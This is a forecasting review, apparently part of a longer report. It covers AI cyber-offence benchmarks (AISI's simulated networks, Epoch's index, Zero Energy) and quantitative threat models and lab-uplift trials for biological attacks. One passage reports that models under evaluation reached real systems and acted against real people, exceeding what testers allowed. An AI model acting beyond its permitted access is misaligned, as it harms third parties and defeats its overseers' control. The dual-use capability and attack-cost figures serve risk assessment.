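Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were far above both of AISI's trends. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the two doubling times give these forecasts:

| Doubling time | Horizon six months later | Time needed to reach eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 27 minutes | 39 months |
| 4.7 months | 39 minutes | 23 months |

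AISI's set includes six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours in six months would require doubling about every five weeks.

That calculation probably exaggerates the speed, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time. However, even a starting point twice as high would remove only one of the five doublings. The new models clearly beat the trend, but their end point is more uncertain than the starting point, because AISI has timed few human attempts at the six longest tasks and none of its tasks takes more than 12 hours. It therefore can't tell where the new models would start to fail, or by how much they beat the trend.

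AISI states that its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", so it didn't make a forecast that failed. But AISI also tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and a government that plans around a doubling time is using it as a forecast.

Such a planner could easily have been overconfident. Doubling times of 4.1 and 5.0 months give horizons of 44 and 37 minutes after six months. That narrow range only shows how much the estimate depends on any one past model, and doesn't include the chance that the trend itself will change. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 in a single winter, which was better evidence of how wrong the next forecast might be.

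The results on the simulated networks were also surprising. A newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI received took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It was also the first model to complete the industrial site, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed the industrial site.

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be luck, because two equally good versions would differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. The result on the industrial site makes a real improvement more likely. Either way, a forecast that "Mythos Preview will complete The Last Ones in at least 5 of 10 attempts" would have been false for one version and true for the other, so forecasters need to specify the version as well as the model's name.

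### Did general ability jump too?

Forecasters could have missed the jump in hacking ability because AI in general improved faster than they expected, or because hacking alone did. In the second case, they could have missed it even with a perfect forecast of general ability.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures the jump in hacking ability. Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index, using a variant of the method behind its general index, and compared new models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

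The index isn't fully independent of AISI's evidence, because it includes AISI's hacking challenges and simulated networks. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. On several older benchmarks, both models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. Some people who saw little difference between the models had compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

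General software skill seems to have stayed much closer to its trend. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included.

A rough calculation shows how small that change is. Suppose nine models came out at even intervals over 19 months, and the first eight fell exactly on a 4.2-month trend. If the ninth were seven months ahead of the trend, the fitted doubling time would drop to about 3.5 months. A drop to 4 months would put the ninth a little under two months ahead. The real data are messier, and METR's tasks may have been too short to measure the full improvement.

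The general index supports the same conclusion, since its top score in late October 2026 was roughly where January's straight-line projection put it. That doesn't rule out a temporary jump in April followed by slower growth. But the evidence as a whole suggests that forecasters mainly underestimated progress in hacking, not progress in general. The forecasts for Cybench in 2025 had also been too low.

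This could have happened without Anthropic training the model specially for hacking. A break-in takes many steps, so a modest general gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of complete attacks, and the index includes tests of complete attacks. A forecaster who used general ability to predict hacking would still have been wrong, because hacking ability rises steeply with general ability.

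Models had been improving at hacking for years, but even the low end of Epoch's interval puts Mythos Preview three months early, and developers and defenders need those months to prepare. In *the ai security landscape*, a speaker for the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association that represents leading developers, argues that models' hacking abilities follow "a longstanding trendline" and were not an unexpected jump. This is true of the direction but hard to reconcile with the timing.

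### Exploiting known flaws and finding new ones

An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then work out how to exploit it. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index test the second skill. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting known flaws, but Epoch is much less sure whether the model was a major advance in finding new ones.

At first sight, the figures for new flaws look just as dramatic. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Yet the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look as well as on how good their tools are:

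flaws found = spending on the search × flaws found per dollar

The May figure is 3.6 times the baseline. If the number of flaws found per dollar stayed the same, spending 3.6 times as much on searching would produce that rise without any improvement in the models. Spending did go up. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to secure their software, and OpenAI ran a similar programme. Without knowing what these organisations spent on searching before and after, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from higher spending and how much from better models.

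Some evidence also suggests that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. Epoch cites the startup AISLE, which found that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The widely used software library curl was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

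Glasswing partners were more enthusiastic. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated the model on par with elite security researchers. But Anthropic gave the partners free credits, so they aren't neutral. Epoch thinks the model's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered, which would still save defenders a lot of work.

Tests that give different models the same challenges are much better evidence than counts of discovered flaws. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has a set of challenges on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models from the second half of 2026:

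| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Models were therefore getting better at finding flaws by late 2026, regardless of what happened in April. The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty grades don't match how hard the challenges are for models. The zeros in the last row don't prove that models are far from solving elite challenges.

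By contrast, the measure of exploiting known flaws could barely register further improvement. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the two benchmarks that had helped Epoch distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5.

### How long rivals took to catch up

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Within weeks, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview, and had done better than Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges. AISI later reported GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10.

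On those results, the forecast was wrong almost immediately. It looks better when GPT-5.5 is compared with the newer version of Mythos Preview, which was clearly ahead on the simulated networks and about four months ahead on Epoch's index. Anthropic's forecast didn't define "similar", so both its supporters and its critics can cite evidence.

The low end of Anthropic's range was reasonable if rivals were exactly on trend, because a company on trend would take about seven months to match a model that was seven months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI was ahead of the trend too. Anthropic could see its own unreleased model but not OpenAI's. Any developer predicting how long its lead will last has this problem, and should put substantial weight on the possibility that a rival has made the same advance.

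A forecast based on past gaps between models did better. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

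AISI warned that these results didn't show whether open models would repeat April's jumps. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Someone who assumed that the gap of four to seven months would continue could still have forecast that an open model would match Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, and the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. This is one success, on tests from one institute, but the forecast could be made just by assuming that other developers would reproduce the jump in hacking abilities after the usual delay, without a theory of why the jump had happened.

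### A harder network

After Mythos Preview, AISI spent five months building a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence that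 progress is slowing.

Sol always failed and the Astra models always succeeded, so forecasters have almost no trend to fit. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate above about 78%, but that estimate applies only to this network.

The two successful models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. When every run succeeds, forecasters can extrapolate the cost of a success instead of the success rate. Attackers care about the cost of an attack as well as whether it works.

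The result is harder to interpret because a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The models had no login details, and AISI had switched off internet access. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so that testers can measure breaking in separately from moving through the network afterwards.

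OpenAI had anticipated some of this. In August, it announced that it could not rule out that the upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model can meet that threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI's results support the rating. The warning was useful for deciding on safeguards before release, but it came from tests on a model that already existed, too late to inform the decision to train it.

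### Defended systems and real attacks

Like The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no active defenders, so it doesn't show how the models would do against a well-defended company. AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them. Thesis9 adds that Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

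On the other hand, many real networks are poorly defended. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems while developers and testers were evaluating them, in most cases by basic means. AISI was among the testers whose models acted against real people and systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and resumed most of them around the start of October. The pause interrupted some of its measurements while hacking ability was rising quickly.

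Real attacks lagged behind the benchmark scores. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By late September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a rise in the exploitation of flaws that matched the surge in discoveries.

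Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had been affected, and that one AI hacking tool was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission. The NCSC gave no figures in these statements. The total number of attacks may also not have risen, because some attackers may have switched to AI tools.

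The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thinks good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it saw. It attributes the low cost of the attacks largely to free hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. In AISI's July figures, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that was much less capable.

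A forecast of what the best model could do was a poor guide to the attacks of autumn 2026. The attacks depended more on the price and availability of weaker models, and on how many organisations had neglected their security. Forecasters would have predicted them better by following the open models, which were several months behind the best one.

The attacks so far have also been easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that this may change if the makers of future tools prioritise stealth. It expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

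In a longer-range forecast, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Unlike the warning about "coming months", this forecast has a deadline, but scoring it will require a rule for how much of an attack AI must carry out for the attack to count as AI-powered.

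## Predicting harm: threat models and the case of biological weapons

The attacks of autumn 2026 depended on more than the best AI model's hacking ability. To predict harm, a forecaster also has to estimate how many people would attack, how often they would try, what defences they would meet and how much damage they would do. Researchers have built quantitative models that combine such estimates for hacking and for biological weapons. These models show which assumptions matter most, but their results are very uncertain. In one model of biological attacks, the top of the range for the yearly risk is 70 times the bottom.

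### From an ability to expected harm

To turn a threat model into a number, forecasters usually multiply four quantities:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI draws in 20 more groups, lets each group attack twice as many companies and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises 3.6-fold to $72 million, even though no single factor more than doubles. Better defences reduce the expected harm, mostly by lowering the success rate.

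Testing a model's abilities provides evidence about only part of this formula. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody can say whether AI increases the risk of biological attacks without a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. They found the existing studies immature and often speculative.

How much AI helps an attacker also depends on who the attacker is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, explains that lone attackers mainly gain information and help with problems, but still lack practical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same information. Insiders can get round checks that would stop an outsider. States gain the least in relative terms because they are already capable, though even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. A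 forecaster therefore can't use an uplift figure measured on beginners in a threat model about a state laboratory.

### Turning benchmark scores into damage

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has made the most detailed attempt to connect benchmark scores to harm. It began with a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which linked one benchmark to one part of an attack. SaferAI relied on expert judgement because, it argued, AI-assisted attacks have little historical precedent. Nuclear regulators use expert estimates for similar reasons.

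In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended the method and built nine threat models. Each has its own attacker, target and attack method, and the attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to state spies who steal data. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so readers can't infer from the set how often AI makes attacks worse.

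For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the yearly damage without useful AI, from incident data, case studies and expert review. This baseline is already uncertain because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. The researchers then split the attack into the steps it requires and calculated the chance of completing all of them:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

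Here s₁ to sₙ stand for success at each step, and B is the AI model's level on a benchmark. Each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the previous step, so the steps don't have to be independent.

B comes from either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and selected five. A model's level is the hardest of these tasks it can solve. This lets them ask experts concrete questions, such as how many groups would attempt the attack if they had a model that could solve a particular task.

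Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine agreed to work through one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them.

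Suppose an expert thinks that 60 groups would most likely attempt the attack at some level of AI ability, with a minimum of 40 and a maximum of 200. For quantities like this, the researchers use a lopsided curve with

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

which gives 80 here. The mean is higher than the best guess because the true number could be far above 60 but not far below it. If all four factors in the harm formula were this skewed, and independent of one another, multiplying the best guesses would give less than a third of the expected harm.

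Murray and colleagues avoid this error with a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Many runs together produce a distribution of possible damage. Drawing all the values in a run from one expert preserves the connection between that expert's answers, since someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often.

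#### How much the experts matter

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. The ransomware scenario is the only one with estimates from both people and the model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

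The other eight scenarios rely only on the simulated experts. If the simulated experts also underestimate quantities in those scenarios, most of the published increases are too small, though nobody knows whether the human experts were right.

With the best models of autumn 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven scenarios and below it in two (state espionage and ransomware against large companies). The method probably explains at least part of these two decreases. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

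Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements, which is hard with a rating such as "medium risk". The method also can't distinguish models that have passed the hardest benchmark task, and the best score on Cybench had already reached 82% by the end of 2025.

### One parameter in a model of biological attacks

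Biological attacks are so rare that forecasters have even less data on them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, models a single threat, in which a lone attacker or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given education, the share who could make the virus, the share who would also overcome the practical obstacles to an attack, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

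Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI gives strong help with both laboratory work and planning, without added safeguards. In that future, 11% of science and engineering graduates could make the virus, up from 1% in the baseline. The last column of the table below multiplies Righetti's rounded central estimates, using a 20% chance that an attack starts an epidemic.

| Group | People | Could make the virus | Would try, per million per year | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
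|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.03% → 0.69% |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.21% |
| Total | | | | 0.16% → 1.14% |

If only the graduates' success rate changed, from 1% to 11%, the total risk would only triple, to about 0.47%, because most of the baseline risk comes from people with doctorates. The remaining two-thirds of the increase depends on Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups, and that more people would try if they were more likely to succeed. Researchers can measure the graduates' success rate in a trial with a harmless substitute, but they can't test experimentally how many people would attempt an attack.

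Righetti's own simulation, which draws each quantity from a range, gives a yearly risk of 0.15% in the baseline and 1.05% with AI. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and 0.15% to 12.75% with AI. These ranges overlap, so a high estimate of today's risk can exceed a low estimate of the risk with much better AI.

Better tests of AI would do little to narrow the baseline range. Righetti attributes the width of the results mainly to uncertainty about how many PhD biologists would want to carry out an attack and how severe the worst epidemics could be.

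Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The medians were 0.1% in the baseline and 0.6% with AI. This sixfold increase was close to Righetti's sevenfold one, so the relative effect of AI was less controversial than the level of risk. But the reviewers had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their estimates towards Righetti's. Even so, some gave ranges for the same quantity that didn't overlap.

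### A virology test that models passed years early

Another way to forecast harm is to ask experts to estimate the final risk directly, instead of its separate factors, first as things stand and then assuming AI has reached a particular ability. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

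The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. This was one of the 13 abilities in the study.

Most participants didn't expect a model to match the top team before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, only months after the survey. The institute thinks models had probably also reached a second of the abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

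Test scores were already rising quickly. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) found that the best score on a text-only version of the virology test had more than quadrupled between models released in November 2022 and April 2025. On that version, o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

The experts' answers are too inconsistent to conclude that the risk is now 1.5%. They put the risk at 1.5% if AI reached a certain test score, but at only 1.25% if it enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, which would be much stronger evidence of danger. The difference may just be noise, but the two abilities should not have produced nearly the same answer. Many respondents may have treated any impressive result as a sign that AI had become generally dangerous, without working through how the ability would lead to an epidemic.

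The estimates also depended heavily on defences. The 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept model weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. A risk forecast based only on a model's abilities would have missed most of this difference.

### What 153 beginners could do

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities in biology, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 to find out whether models that score well on biology tests also help beginners in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

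The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off. Each person worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The laboratory had the necessary equipment and materials, but the participants got hardly any instructions. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

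The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which together represent the skills needed to make a virus. The trial used a harmless virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) completed all three tasks.

Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict these figures. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports the answers.

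| Forecasters | Internet group | Model group | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The two studies seem at first to show opposite mistakes. Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a written test and overestimated how much they would help people in a laboratory.

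### Did forecasters really overestimate uplift?

Only nine people in the trial finished, so one more or one fewer would have changed a group's rate by more than a percentage point. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some of the forecasts were still clearly wrong. If 27% of such beginners could finish with a model's help, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. The 12% forecast for the internet group fit the results better, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

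Whether the forecasters were wrong about uplift depends on the measure used. They expected models to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. The trial rules that out, since a rough 95% interval for the actual difference runs from −9 to +6 points. But they also expected the model group to succeed 2.3 times as often, and the trial's 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result therefore doesn't rule out that models doubled the success rate while leaving it low.

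Using the result in a threat model requires both the starting rate and the ratio. The virologists were the furthest off on how many people would finish, but they implied the smallest ratio, which is very close to the 1.3 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks by pooling information from the whole trial. The match may be luck, since there were only 17 virologists and the pooled estimate has a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.4.

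#### Partial progress

The groups differed more on individual tasks. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
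| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Even there, the difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had more people complete the step in 21 of the 22 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 22 separate results would be. A statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps gave an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

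So models probably did help, but eight weeks may have been too short for that help to increase the number of people who finished. Someone with more time might turn a better start into a finished product. But a real attacker would face difficulties the trial left out, such as getting materials, setting up a laboratory and connecting the separate tasks into one process. The trial doesn't show whether the extra time or the extra difficulties would matter more.

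#### Older models and untrained users

The results also come from models that are now more than a year old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They studied a planning step in the DNA task that people could complete on a computer, where a model should have been most useful.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who reached this step as having got it right. Only 12 completed the task, so the practical work seemed to be the hard part. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count suggested.

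The models had often given wrong advice. The researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is good evidence that part of the gap between test scores and laboratory results came from limitations of the earlier models rather than a permanent need for hands-on experience.

It doesn't show that the 27% forecast would be right today. The 29 people with a workable plan may have been more careful than the rest, so the others might not have reached 41% even with good advice. Producing the virus was a second bottleneck. Only 18% of the model group managed it, using DNA that the researchers supplied. If better advice had helped everyone complete the DNA task and changed nothing else, at most 18% could have finished all three core tasks. To reach 27%, newer models would have to help with the other practical work too.

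Some of the difficulty came from how people used the models. Four in ten members of the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used models more didn't do better at growing cells, so encouraging beginners to ask more questions might not have helped.

#### Written tasks, experts and different forecasters

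A separate study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), suggests that the gap lies between written and laboratory work, not just between testing a model alone and testing a person who uses it. The study gave beginners several sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, except on a long-answer virology test, where people with and without models scored about the same. Someone who had measured uplift only on the short questions would have greatly overestimated how well beginners would do in a laboratory.

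The trial also left out the people who account for most of the risk in some threat models. In the baseline of Luca Righetti's threat model, about three-quarters of the risk comes from biologists with doctorates, who already have the practical skills that the beginners lacked and can more easily recognise bad advice. They might gain more from a model than beginners do, or less because they need it less. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial, has called for work on expert trials to begin now. Righetti (METR, 2026) notes that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the task is original research.

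Finally, different people made the two sets of forecasts. This probably doesn't explain why their mistakes went in opposite directions, because each study included both experts and superforecasters, and both groups erred in the same direction within each study. Timing is a likelier explanation. The trial's forecasters answered after o3's results on the virology test had appeared. They may have learned that models were better at biology than expected and assumed too quickly that this would help beginners in the laboratory.

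Forecasters therefore appear to have underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated the practical uplift that mid-2025 models gave beginners. The underestimate is well supported, since models reached the score years before most people expected, but the overestimate is much less certain.

### How forecasters revised their risk estimates

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' forecast that didn't assume models would pass the virology test. By the time Parry's group answered, models had passed that test, which was expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The definitions and participants differed, so the two forecasts aren't directly comparable, but the result is another reason not to read the 1.5% as an estimate of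 the current risk.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

These changes are modest considering how wrong most people had been about the trial. But the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, such as a virus escaping, which have little to do with beginners' skills, and attacks by states and experts. Someone could therefore greatly lower their estimate of the danger from beginners and still change the total only slightly.

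The forecasters' answers about hypothetical future trials show the same pattern. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.7% if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of beginners succeeded with models and 5% without, and 0.3% if it still found no large uplift. A fivefold difference in laboratory success would thus roughly double the estimated risk. Similarly, in Righetti's model, an elevenfold increase in the graduates' success rate triples the risk if nothing else changes.

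Forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. After learning about the 2025 trial, they predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, which is a very narrow range given that chance could easily produce anything from 1% to 13% in a group of 77, even if the true rate were 7%. The forecasters had seen one another's earlier answers, and many seem to have started from the 2025 result and added a little. They also answered before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures followed from bad advice that newer models no longer give. Their forecasts of uplift may therefore be too low, although they overestimated it in 2025.

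### Trials published since

The largest newer study tested planning rather than laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Amazon tested one of its models before release with 527 participants who had limited training in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One group wrote attack plans using only internet search, a second used the model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then used it to improve the plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

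Amazon decided in advance that the model would count as providing "material uplift" if it improved some score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans improved the least.

The rule is strict. A model that helped people a lot with new plans but not with revisions would not meet it, so "no material uplift" in biology doesn't mean no help at all. But experts can only guess whether a plan would work, and nobody could carry one out to check. Amazon added safeguards in response to the radiological results, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a second round of tests.

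The study also shows the risk of predicting uplift from the quality of a model's answers, as the proposed regression from benchmarks to uplift would do. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but the model provided material uplift only for the radiological plans. In the chemical group, people who had only internet search apparently did about as well without the model's instructions.

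In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection reported a small trial of its model Beam. Beginners planned how to make a dangerous virus with help from either an unfinished version of Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the result was not statistically significant, and the trial covered only one virus and involved no laboratory work. The comparison is still useful for a company deciding whether to release a model, because the baseline is AI that people can already get. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

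Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. In the METR article, Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months to check the cheaper tests that developers give each new model in between. A forecaster working before training could also use the trials to correct the step from a predicted test score to a prediction about people. Righetti warns that this schedule is safe only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once it has released the weights.

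## Acting on a forecast: automated AI research

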